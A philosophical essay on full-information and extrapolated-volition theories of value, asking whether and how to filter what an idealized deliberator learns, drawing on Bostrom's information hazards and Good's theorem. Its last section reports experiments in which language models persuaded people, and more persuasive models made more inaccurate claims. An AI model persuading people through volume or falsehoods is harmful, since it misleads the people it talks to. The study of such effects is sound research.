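# Filtering what an idealized deliberator learns, and the circularity of choosing the filter

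## Idealized deliberators and the case for a filter

Several theories in ethics tie what is good for a person to what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. This hypothetical version of her, the idealized deliberator, starts with her actual character and history and then gains information and powers of reasoning that she lacks. On full-information accounts, which are among these theories, a person's good depends on what she would want if she had all the relevant information. Some writers on artificial intelligence use a similar standard for what a very capable machine should do on people's behalf. They call it extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes to be.

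Most of what the deliberator learns will help her. But some truths and arguments might spoil her judgment, or replace her values with others, without teaching her anything. A theorist who takes that possibility seriously will want a filter to control what reaches her. It is hard to see how anyone could design one without first deciding what she ought to value, which is what the exercise was supposed to find out.

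### Why actual wishes are not enough

The case for consulting a better-informed person starts from ordinary mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She could get what she wants and be no better off. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to, so she would benefit from something she doesn't want. Loeb (1995) gives more everyday examples. His wish to see a certain man hanged would vanish if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused, and his wish to leave philosophy for lifeguarding would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the later desire looks like an improvement, apparently because of the information.

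Sobel traces the philosophical version to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. Sobel lists Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls, Hare, Harsanyi and Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed accounts of this sort. They differ over how much the deliberator knows. Brandt required only available information, though Rosati (1995) regards full information as the natural next step for his view, given the obvious objections to requiring less. Railton's deliberator is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and makes no errors of reasoning. On Railton's account, what matters is what this informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want. For example, an expert has no use for a beginner's manual but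 may well want his younger self to have had one.

### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known version in the literature on AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked, but Yudkowsky thinks they have not helped him, because Fred will be disappointed and will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, since he wanted the box with the diamond all along.

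He then extends the idea to everyone. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It should do so only where the results converge and people's wishes cohere.

"Knew more" adds facts, which change Fred's choice from box A to box B but don't change his interest in diamonds. "Thought faster" adds reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple way of doing it with three ropes and a teddy bear, even if they learned no new facts. Yudkowsky also uses "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter, as a mind might with more neurons or computing power.

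In both examples the end stays fixed and only the route to it changes, which is partly why they are so persuasive. In other examples the end itself changes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI alignment, lists exposure to more arguments as a separate direction of extrapolation from greater knowledge and greater self-knowledge. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Presumably a clever enough talk could also make them want revenge again.

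The clause about the people we wish we were goes further, giving the deliberator a different temperament as well as better information. Yudkowsky's Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. The less hateful Fred he hopes to become would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

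Yudkowsky raises the problem that an idealized deliberator could change so much that it is no longer Fred in any useful sense. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of an AI to be. Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he cannot yet formulate, and different possible Freds would write different code. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise those Freds. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person it belongs to. Fred's volition about box B is very close, while his volition about the AI code is distant, and his mind could change a great deal before he reached it.

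Yudkowsky remarks in passing that some of the ways ideas spread between people may not be worth extrapolating, and gives the example of a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Excluding them would already be a small filter. He leaves the choice of what to exclude to the extrapolated volition itself, although the inputs in question would help shape it. Arbital acknowledges that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

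### Making a value or detecting it

The general view behind many of these proposals is idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, if and only if, and because, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some procedure of idealization. "Intrinsically" means for its own sake, and "relative to a person" means that the value gives reasons to her and perhaps to nobody else. The attitudes might be desires, commitments or considered judgments. The definition doesn't specify the procedure, which could consist of full information, a very long argument, the removal of biases, or some mixture of these.

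The word "because" separates the constitutive view from the tracking view. Suppose friendship were valuable whatever anyone thought of it, and every well-informed person came to see this. The "if and only if" would then hold for friendship, but its value would explain the attitudes. The tracking view takes idealized attitudes to be evidence of a value that exists independently of them. On the constitutive view, the attitudes make the thing valuable for her, and there is no further fact to detect. Sobel treats this as the defining commitment of a subjective account of well-being, on which the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it.

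David Enoch turned this difference into an objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel sets out in order to answer. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism to make it a better guide to the time, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to repair. Enoch argued that the natural reason for improving the deliberator is therefore available only to those who hold the tracking view. On his argument, anyone who thinks that desires create value should be content with the desires people already have, or else owes a special explanation for improving the deliberator.

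Sobel's explanation is that information gives the deliberator an accurate grasp of what the options would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses her palate between flavours, makes sure that she is equally hungry each time and varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. None of this requires knowing which flavour ought to win, and the test can be run double-blind. This seems a good answer for pineapple and for Fred's boxes. But the tester's precautions are themselves a modest filter, because they govern the form and order of what she tastes. Everyone accepts them because everyone agrees that toothpaste isn't part of the ice cream. When the question is how to live, it is much less clear which influences should be kept out.

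Someone who holds the tracking view can defend a filter on the grounds that it keeps out truths that make the deliberator worse at detecting value. This defense requires some independent idea of where the value lies, or at least of which states of mind are reliable. On the constitutive view, a truth cannot lead the deliberator away from the right answer, because there is no right answer until she has finished deliberating. Someone who holds this view and wants a filter must therefore explain the damage in some other way.

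### The honest civil servant

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) is the usual source for an example that causes considerable trouble for full-information accounts. A civil servant refuses bribes, but he may stay honest only because he doesn't dwell vividly on what the bribes would buy.

Railton's standard calls for vivid information, so the idealized civil servant pictures the house by the lake and the early retirement in full and accurate detail. These pictures make him want the money more than he wants to be honest, and he wants his actual self to take it. The account then implies that bribes would be good for the civil servant and that his honesty was a kind of oversight. Most people would instead say that he was a decent man and something wore him down. Treating the idealized self as an adviser to the actual one, as Railton does, doesn't help here, because the adviser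 now favors taking the bribes.

A defender could accept the result. Sobel notes that such accounts have usually allowed some informed desires to fall outside a person's own good, which leaves room for self-sacrifice. A defender might add that a bribe can be good for the man who takes it and still be wrong. This position is tolerable as a theory of well-being but worse as a plan for action, since an AI that acted on the man's extrapolated volition would help him take bribes.

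Or the defender could ask for still more vividness, so that the civil servant also pictures the applicants he has cheated, the trial, and his daughter reading about it in the newspaper. For many people this would probably restore the balance. Whether it does for him depends on how strongly he responds to each picture, and a lake house is easier to picture than a slight decline in the quality of public administration. If he stays honest only when the pictures come in the right proportions, someone has to decide what those proportions are.

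Removing vivid acquaintance from the theory would deal with the civil servant case, but it would also lose much of what made idealization attractive. The civil servant already knows that money buys houses, and dwelling on this adds force without adding any new proposition. The pineapple case, however, needs more than propositions, since no list of facts about pineapple will convey how it tastes.

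The case may illustrate a more general worry about full-information accounts. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's concern that the limitations these accounts idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The civil servant's inattention to luxury looks like such a limitation, because it is a gap in his awareness that is also part of how he manages to be honest.

A real patient may decline a diagnosis because the news would make her last months miserable. An idealized deliberator is hypothetical, so nobody suffers from what she learns. The worry is instead about her verdict, because learning a truth may change her attitudes without improving her understanding. Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazards" for risks of harm from the spread of true information. These include harms to the person who learns it, but such harms matter in the deliberator's case only insofar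 as they distort what she ends up wanting.

### Filtering what goes in and discarding what comes out

A filter is a rule that determines which truths, arguments or experiences reach the idealized deliberator, and in what form and order. Let *p* be the actual person and *T* all the truths, arguments and experiences she might take in. A filter *F* turns *T* into a sequence *F(T)*, with each item presented in a particular form. Let *V(p, F(T))* be the values she holds after taking in that sequence. The choice between two filters *F* and *G* matters for *p* only if *V(p, F(T))* differs from *V(p, G(T))*, so if every filter that anyone could seriously propose gave her the same values, there would be no point in disputing which to use.

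A filter of this kind can work without removing any facts. In the civil servant's case, a crude filter would hide from him the fact that money buys houses, which would leave him absurdly ignorant. A subtler one would let him know this but spare him the long afternoons of picturing the lake. A filter does not give the deliberator falsehoods, although someone who hears only part of the truth may well draw false conclusions from it. Even a theorist who lets the deliberator learn everything has to choose how, because the deliberator must learn the facts in some order and with some degree of vividness. If the order affects the outcome, specifying that the deliberator learns everything does not determine a single result.

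Filtering what an idealized deliberator learns differs from the more familiar practice of excluding objectionable preferences after people have formed them. John Harsanyi, whose essay on morality and rational behaviour appears in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), first corrected people's preferences for ignorance and careless reasoning, then left antisocial ones, such as sadistic preferences, out of the utilitarian sum. He needed a separate rule for sadistic preferences because better information does not reliably remove them.

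Goodin (1995) defends the practice more fully in *Laundering preferences*. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied preferences must treat a starving man's getting a meal and a sadist's getting his way as the same kind of gain. The common remedy is to give people rights, which block certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin would rather not count the nasty preferences at all, partly because a state that counts them has already shown disrespect to their targets. He looks for grounds for excluding them within the person's own preferences. For instance, if someone wishes he didn't have a certain desire, leaving it out respects what he wants overall.

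Goodin calls his remedy an input filter and rights an output filter. These terms can cause confusion because they describe a social decision, which takes in preferences and produces policies. For a single deliberator, preferences are the output, so a filter on what she learns works one stage earlier than anything in Goodin's scheme.

It matters in practice whether a filter applies to what the deliberator learns or to the preferences she ends up with. Suppose the civil servant's picturing has made him want bribes. A rule against antisocial preferences can remove that desire, but it can't undo other changes that may have come with it, such as a change in his opinion of colleagues who live on their salaries. A filter on what he learns would have prevented all of these changes. Removing a preference does have the advantage that anyone can see what was removed and argue about it. A filter on learning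 leaves no trace in the verdict, because the deliberator doesn't know what she was kept from learning, and her answer looks as well informed as it would have without the filter.

Anyone who proposes a filter has to say what it keeps out and under what description. Excluding "truths that would corrupt him" is no use until someone can tell corruption from an unwelcome discovery. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. The civil servant might ban every argument he dislikes, an outsider would bring values of his own, and relying on the deliberator's finished values would be circular. Finally, suppose the filtered deliberator favours honesty, and the civil servant learns that she does so only because somebody hid the lake house from her. He may reasonably ask why her opinion should count for more than his own.

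## Bostrom's hazards to the knower

Anyone deciding which truths to keep from the civil servant needs some idea of how a truth can do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", and he names more than thirty types. He leaves out harm from false information, such as the belief that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because much of that harm is obvious.

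Bostrom catalogues these harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks those questions would need answers before anyone drew conclusions about policy. In the discussion below Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer, its author adds that a hazard is a risk of some harm, which need not be a net harm. A truth can therefore pose a hazard and still be well worth learning, as with the diagnosis of a treatable cancer, which most patients would want despite it being bad news.

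A hazard to the knower is an information hazard in which learning a truth harms the person who learns it. Most of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue threaten other people instead. For example, reading the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen doesn't harm the biologist, but the sequence may help somebody else make a weapon. Convergence Analysis finds no established name for the hazards that harm the knower directly, and notes that some people use "information hazard" as if it meant only these.

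Some of these hazards depend on other people. Two doctors refused to sign a false certificate for the death of Stalin's second wife, and a court later sentenced both to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. Blackmail works only once the victim knows that the blackmailer has something to reveal. Neither danger matters much for an idealized deliberator, because nobody can put a hypothetical person on trial or threaten her. A filter would mainly need to exclude truths that harm her through their effects on her own mind.

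### Six ways of taking in a truth

Bostrom first classifies hazards by the form in which information is conveyed. Detailed data, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon, can be dangerous, and so can a bare idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to something already public can also create a risk, because an adversary with countless possible weapons to consider learns which ones his enemy fears. Information can also provide a template to copy, such as a rival firm's organization or another person's manner. Signaling conveys information about the sender, so serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots for fear of what working on it would suggest about them. Evocation hazard is the risk that a particular way of presenting something will "activate undesirable mental states and processes". For example, a vivid account of an event may set off reactions that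 a dry one would not.

Signaling hazards hardly concern the deliberator, since she has no audience. Attention, template and evocation hazards do, because each can change a person without giving her a new fact. The civil servant's long afternoons of picturing the lake combine an attention hazard with an evocation hazard, although Bostrom's examples of attention hazards involve adversaries, not a man alone with his thoughts.

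Bostrom suggests that choosing a suitable format and context for the information may remedy distraction and some biases. But someone has to judge which format is suitable, and a dry account of a famine could mislead a deliberator as badly as a vivid account of a lake house.

### Three standards of harm

Bostrom's second classification sorts hazards by effect. One group is adversarial risks, in which knowledge strengthens an enemy or competitor. The others are risks to norms and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology, and risks from development, such as those that followed from nuclear physics. The hazards that matter for the deliberator are in the groups on error and on valuable states.

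Bostrom's groups of hazards are not much help to someone designing a filter. The designer needs to know whether the truth has harmed the accuracy of a person's beliefs, her well-being, or her character and values, because that determines how anyone could detect the damage. But the group on irrationality and error includes the loss of a useful bias, after which she makes fewer errors than before, and bad company, which may leave her beliefs as accurate as ever.

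| Hazard | How a truth does the harm | Standard of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | It combines with false or incomplete beliefs and sends her in a bad direction | Accuracy |
| Biasing | It triggers or strengthens a bias | Accuracy |
| De-biasing | It removes a bias that was useful to her or to others | Well-being |
| Disappointment | It is bad news | Well-being |
| Spoiler | It ends fun that depended on suspense | Well-being |
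| Belief-constituted value | It disturbs a state of knowledge or attention that was itself part of her good | Well-being |
| Distraction and temptation | It pulls her attention or appetite where she would rather it did not go | Character and values |
| Role model | It gives her a bad example, which rubs off | Character and values |
| Mindset | It changes her basic attitude for the worse | Character and values |
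| Neuropsychological | It alters her mind for the worse because of how human brains happen to work | Any of the three |
| Evocation (a mode) | Its presentation sets off an unwanted state of mind | Any of the three |

### Truths that lead to error

Bob is Bostrom's example of someone exposed to an ideological hazard. He believes that everything in a certain scripture is literally true, and he is committed to following all its commands. He doesn't know that it contains the words "Thou shalt drink sea water". If someone tells him, he will drink sea water and be harmed, because of what he already believed and not because the information was false.

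Bostrom illustrates a biasing hazard with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African, a question that Bostrom simplifies to the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel tended to give a higher estimate, so learning a true but plainly irrelevant fact biased their answers.

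Neither case gives much reason to hide anything from an idealized deliberator. A fully informed Bob would know what sea water does to the body and that his scripture contains mistakes. A fully informed deliberator would have a list of the United Nations' members and wouldn't need to guess. Bostrom himself says that some ideological hazards are dangerous because the information is partial, and that the best response may be to supply more. He also describes an information-burying hazard, in which irrelevant material hides what matters, as when lawyers answer a subpoena with huge quantities of archives. By his definition, this makes relevant information harder to find only for agents with limited computational resources.

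It also helps that the deliberator doesn't act while he is still learning. If the actual Bob reads the verse on Monday and a book on toxicology on Tuesday, the book may come too late to stop him from acting on the verse. Nobody consults the idealized Bob until he has read both.

Decision theory gives this optimism some general support. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, on certain assumptions, a person who maximizes expected utility never lowers her expectations by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Let *u(a)* be the value of the outcome of an act *a*, and let *e* range over the things she might learn, each with probability *P(e)*. Good's result is that

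Σₑ *P(e)* · maxₐ *E[u(a) | e]* ≥ maxₐ *E[u(a)]*

The right-hand side is what she can expect if she chooses now, and the left-hand side is what she can expect if she learns first. After learning, she can still take the act that looks best now. If she took it whatever she learned, the two sides would be equal, so she gains whenever what she learns gives her reason to switch.

Suppose Fred, from Yudkowsky's example, thinks it 60 percent likely that the diamond is in box A. If he chooses now, he has a 60 percent chance of getting it. Following a free tip that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever box holds the diamond, would raise his chance to 80 percent. If the tip were right only 55 percent of the time, he would stick with box A regardless and lose nothing by hearing it. Good's result concerns what Fred should expect before he hears the tip, so the tip can still mislead him.

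Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the Bayesian lore that nobody should ever turn down free information and that any apparent exception involves information that isn't really free. But some exceptions may not be explained that way. Good assumed that the agent is certain to revise her beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. An agent who thinks she might revise them incorrectly can have reason to refuse free evidence. An idealized deliberator presumably wouldn't make that mistake, but Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that the principle can fail even for people who follow the rule, if their evidence can include substantive facts about the external world. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the existing theories of how such agents should decide. A deliberator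 who is still working out what she values will probably have imprecise desires, so the theorem may not cover her at the stage when a filter would matter most.

Bostrom warns that knowing about human biases, or studying critical philosophy, can supply a careless person with clever arguments for rebutting objections and explaining away inconvenient facts. More brainpower would make this person more biased. Yudkowsky's "thought faster" therefore doesn't protect against biasing hazards unless the deliberator also becomes more willing to follow evidence she dislikes.

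With these reservations, hazards to accuracy seem to shrink as the deliberator improves. But a filter could bring them back, because hiding half the facts about a subject to protect the deliberator's character leaves her with partial information, which was Bob's problem.

### Truths that make life worse

Bostrom's main example of a disappointment hazard is a mother on her deathbed whose only son is fighting in a distant war. The son dies, and a letter with the news is on its way. She will spend her last days in despair if it reaches her quickly, but die in peace if it is slow. Bostrom adds that she might still be better off knowing. She may need to change her will, and on some theories of well-being, being ignorant of what she cares about most makes her life go worse, however content she feels.

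Bostrom's example of a spoiler hazard comes from his own family. His father sometimes missed an important football match because of work and avoided the news until he could watch the repeat. His grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints.

A belief-constituted value hazard need not involve any distress. Someone may value innocence or privacy for its own sake and lose it simply because she or somebody else learns something. Bostrom thinks we are better off knowing little about our friends' bowels. If well-being consists in satisfying preferences, examples are easy to construct, because a person need only have a basic preference not to know about some subject.

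De-biasing hazard is another hazard to the knower. Overrating their abilities may make people happier and help them attract allies. Society may also gain from inventors and entrepreneurs who would never have started if they had known their real chances.

The idealized mother knows that her son is dead, but nobody suffers from this knowledge because she is hypothetical. As an adviser of Railton's kind, she may well want the letter to reach the actual mother late, and she can advise this only because she knows what the letter says. A filter that also kept the news from her, to protect the actual mother's peace of mind, would remove the only adviser who could protect it.

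Hazards to well-being can still distort her verdict. A deliberator stunned by grief may not want anything for anybody. Once Bostrom's father is fully informed, he knows the result of every match ever played, so he can no longer feel suspense about football and may see little point in his actual self's evenings in front of the television.

A defender of Railton could reply that the informed fan should allow for the difference between himself and the man on the sofa. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that Railton's theory provides no standard for doing so. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has developed a fine palate and wants expensive wine, but does not want his actual self to want it, because the actual self would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. This advice is sensible, but it relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being that the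 theory was supposed to explain. Requiring the deliberator to be benevolent doesn't help, since benevolence means wanting to promote somebody's well-being.

The same difficulty affects any claim that grief or boredom has distorted a verdict. Sometimes the person can settle the matter herself. If the idealized mother recovers and then rejects what she wanted in the first week, her earlier state was probably a poor guide. If she never recovers, her critics cannot say that the news has distorted her judgment without some idea of what she ought to want.

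### Truths that change what she cares about

Bostrom's example of a temptation hazard is a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid description of Chateau Petrus Pomerol 1990. He explains temptation as something we succumb to "against our better judgment". The alcoholic still thinks that he shouldn't drink, and the description is bad for him by the standard of that belief. An idealization can deal with the problem by giving him more self-control, or by consulting his judgment instead of his craving.

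The civil servant may be in the same position. If he has pictured the lake house for weeks and still believes that he should refuse the bribe, his idealized self needs self-control more than ignorance. But picturing the house may also change his belief. Taking the bribe would then no longer go against his judgment, and more self-control would only help him take it.

Role model hazards raise the same question. Bostrom advises people who hope to write well against reading too much trash, and people who want lofty sentiments against mean and petty company. He thinks people absorb such influences by a kind of osmosis, even when they know the model is bad and would prefer to resist it. His most serious example is the wave of suicides among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. The aspiring writer is the easier case, because reading trash would frustrate an aim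 she already has. But if she reads enough of it, she may lose that aim and no longer object to how she writes.

Mindset hazard covers changes in a person's whole outlook. Someone who learns a lot about the dark side of human motives, for example, may become cynical. Bostrom cites Nietzsche, who warned that pursuing and valuing history in a certain way can sap the zest for life and inhibit artistic and cultural innovation. Nietzsche blamed an excess of history rather than any single part of it, so a filter that inspected truths one at a time would pass them all and still allow the harm.

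Better reasoning doesn't obviously protect this reader. He may be right about every battle and treaty, but he has lost his appetite for living and making things. One could hold that he was better off with that appetite, or that it depended on not knowing what people are like and he now sees the matter clearly, and more facts about the battles won't settle the question.

Bostrom defines a biasing hazard as exposure to information that leads us further from the truth, so the facts about Africa are enough to show that the wheel misled people. He defines a mindset hazard as a change "in undesirable ways", and says bad role models leave us "corrupted and deformed". To apply these two definitions, someone must already have a view about which attitudes are desirable and which characters are deformed.

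Suppose the civil servant initially values an honest career at 10 and a lake house bought with bribes at 4. The picturing raises the value he places on the house to 15 and leaves honesty at 10, so he takes the bribes. He is 6 worse off by his original values, since he has something worth 4 instead of 10, but 5 better off by his new ones. Good's theorem uses one function *u* on both sides of the inequality, so it cannot be used to determine which of these calculations is right.

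London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that the standard frameworks allow for uncertainty about facts but treat a person's values as fixed. They extend one of these frameworks to cover refinements in values, and prove that a result like Good's holds for refinement. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks moral reflection is a kind of learning. To apply the result to the civil servant, though, we would first have to decide whether his new fondness for lake houses refines his old values or replaces them.

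If learning can improve a person's ends, it can presumably also make them worse. A critic might object that a properly idealized deliberator would not face mindset hazards, because her basic values would stay fixed and new facts would change only her choice of means, as they do for Fred with his boxes. But fixing her values would remove much of what the theorists wanted from idealization, since they expected some people to discover through experience or argument that they had been pursuing the wrong things.

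Bostrom defines neuropsychological hazards as bad effects on our psyches, due to the particular structure of our brains, that "would not arise in more 'idealized' cognitive architectures". In 1997 a flashing explosion in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital, and nobody would object to a deliberator who is immune to flashing lights. But Bostrom has in mind the wider fact that learning reshapes the brain, as new concepts form and old ones change their boundaries. This is also how people come to care about music or about a particular child. A deliberator immune to every such change would be safe from corruption, but tasting pineapple would probably have no effect on her either.

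On the tracking view, hazards to values are also hazards to accuracy. A truth that makes the deliberator indifferent to friendship has led her into error, much as the wheel skewed people's estimates about Africa, although the value of friendship can't be looked up. The constitutive view allows no such error, and philosophers have proposed various other tests for damage, such as whether the change came about through reasons or bypassed them.

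### From a catalogue to a filter

Bostrom says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He therefore doesn't offer his typology as a list of things to exclude. He recognizes that people sometimes have good reasons to cultivate ignorance, as with juries, but he observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

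In a footnote to the passage on role models, Bostrom considers the drawbacks of avoiding bad ones. A wide range of examples gives a person more to choose from, and some acquaintance with vice may make her wiser. "When excessive, the fear of contamination by bad influences is stultifying", he writes, and an extreme love of purity can lead to intolerance and bigotry. So a filter meant to protect the deliberator's character could also damage it. For example, if she has never met a convincing crook, her advice on whom to trust may be of little use.

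The same uncertainty affects ideas. Bostrom takes twentieth-century history as ample evidence that bad ideologies can be extremely dangerous, but he credits the ideology of the American civil rights movement with helping to push back racial discrimination. He thinks telling good ideologies from bad may be no easier than telling good policies from bad, and that "no simple, generally acceptable algorithm exists" for doing so. Excluding radical ideas would not work, because how radical an idea is depends on the status quo. Where slavery is the status quo, abolition is the radical proposal and improving the slaves' working conditions is a more moderate one. If a filter for an idealized slaveholder excluded any argument likely to overturn his whole outlook, he might hear the case for better working conditions but never the case for abolition.

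## Corruption, persuasion and discovery

Someone designing a filter for the slaveholder would want to let through the case for abolition but block inputs that would change him just as much without teaching him anything. She can't tell them apart by how much they change him, so she needs another way to identify corrupting inputs.

### The egoist novel and the bliss machine

Two imaginary cases are useful for testing any such mark. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care about other people only so far as it suits them. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would do the same to her. The novel makes no false claims about the world and no outright errors of logic, and she doesn't usually avoid books. She wants to know whether her idealized self should read it.

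If full information includes the experience of reading this novel, her idealized self becomes an egoist. On the constitutive view, other people's welfare would then have no value of its own relative to her. She could call this brainwashing, but she may instead be discovering a way of life that really is more compelling than her own, and her dismay may be what people tend to feel shortly before they give up a cherished mistake. Once she has read the novel, she will certainly prefer the second explanation, but that isn't evidence for it, because she would prefer it even if she had been brainwashed.

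The other case concerns a machine that produces intense bliss. People who regularly spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good because their brains receive very strong reward signals. But these signals are of the same kind as those from travel, good food or falling in love. Someone who now puts friendship and achievement ahead of pleasure learns that she would come to agree with the users.

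The users may be addicts who approve of their addiction. Or they may have discovered how good the machine is for them, which, like the taste of pineapple, nobody could learn from a description. They do fairly well on Mill's test of competent judges, since they have lived both inside and outside the machine and prefer the inside, while an outsider who dismisses their preference has less experience than they do.

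### False claims and bad arguments

The simplest test treats an input as corrupting if it contains false claims or invalid arguments. This rules out liars, and an orator who convinces his audience that two and two make five. Applying the test requires no opinion about how to live, because anyone can check the claims and the logic, and a fully informed deliberator would do so herself.

However, both difficult cases pass, because the novel contains no false claims and the machine involves no claims at all. The civil servant's picture of the lake house was also accurate.

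True statements can also mislead people when somebody chooses them for their effect. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, insists on an expensive treatment that he has no intention of providing. He tells her truthfully that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, and she decides that the treatment is too risky. An idealized Ms. Jackson would not be misled, because she would infer one rate from the other, but no similar inference would restore the altruist's concern for other people.

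The test also excludes too much. Suppose the slaveholder reads an invented story about a family whose members are sold to different buyers at an auction. Hardly a sentence in it is literally true, yet it makes him see for the first time what he has been doing. Few people would call that corruption. A defender of the test could answer that the story conveys a truth about suffering. But that answer changes the test from whether the sentences are true to whether the work conveys a truth, and admirers of the egoist novel will claim that their book conveys a truth about life as well.

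### What experiments on persuasion found

Truth would still be a useful test in practice if people changed their minds mainly because of false claims. Researchers have recently gathered considerable evidence on this using AI chatbots, which can argue for an assigned position thousands of times and leave a complete transcript.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In a typical session, a participant rated her agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model that was trying to persuade her, and then rated her agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and a politically balanced set of 707 issues, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.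 The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by psychologists, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

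An AI model with web search then checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. Professional fact-checkers who rated a sample largely agreed with it. But accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was greater. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

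The rest of the evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive force once they had allowed for the total number of claims. The number of claims a model made seemed to matter instead, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

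The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations using it averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average condition. A participant in one therefore heard roughly six or seven false claims instead of one, but also about fifteen true claims instead of five, so it is hard to say whether she came out better or worse informed.

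Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who argue competitively or professionally. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

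The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across 13 conditions with human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, so leaving out the false claims made the prediction worse. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. They also associated inaccurate claims with learning a lot as strongly as they did accurate ones.

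These results suggest a limit to what a ban on false claims could achieve. If true and false claims persuade about equally well, an advocate restricted to true claims would probably keep most of his power to persuade, provided he could find enough of them, as he could on most political questions.

But the experiments can't show whether any of the changes were corrupting, because the researchers measured how far opinions moved and not whether they improved. Suppose someone's support for a housing policy rises from 40 to 54 after she hears a dozen sound facts about rents. She may have learned something about housing, or the number of points may have made the case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues mention both possibilities, and also that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person finds most convincing. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

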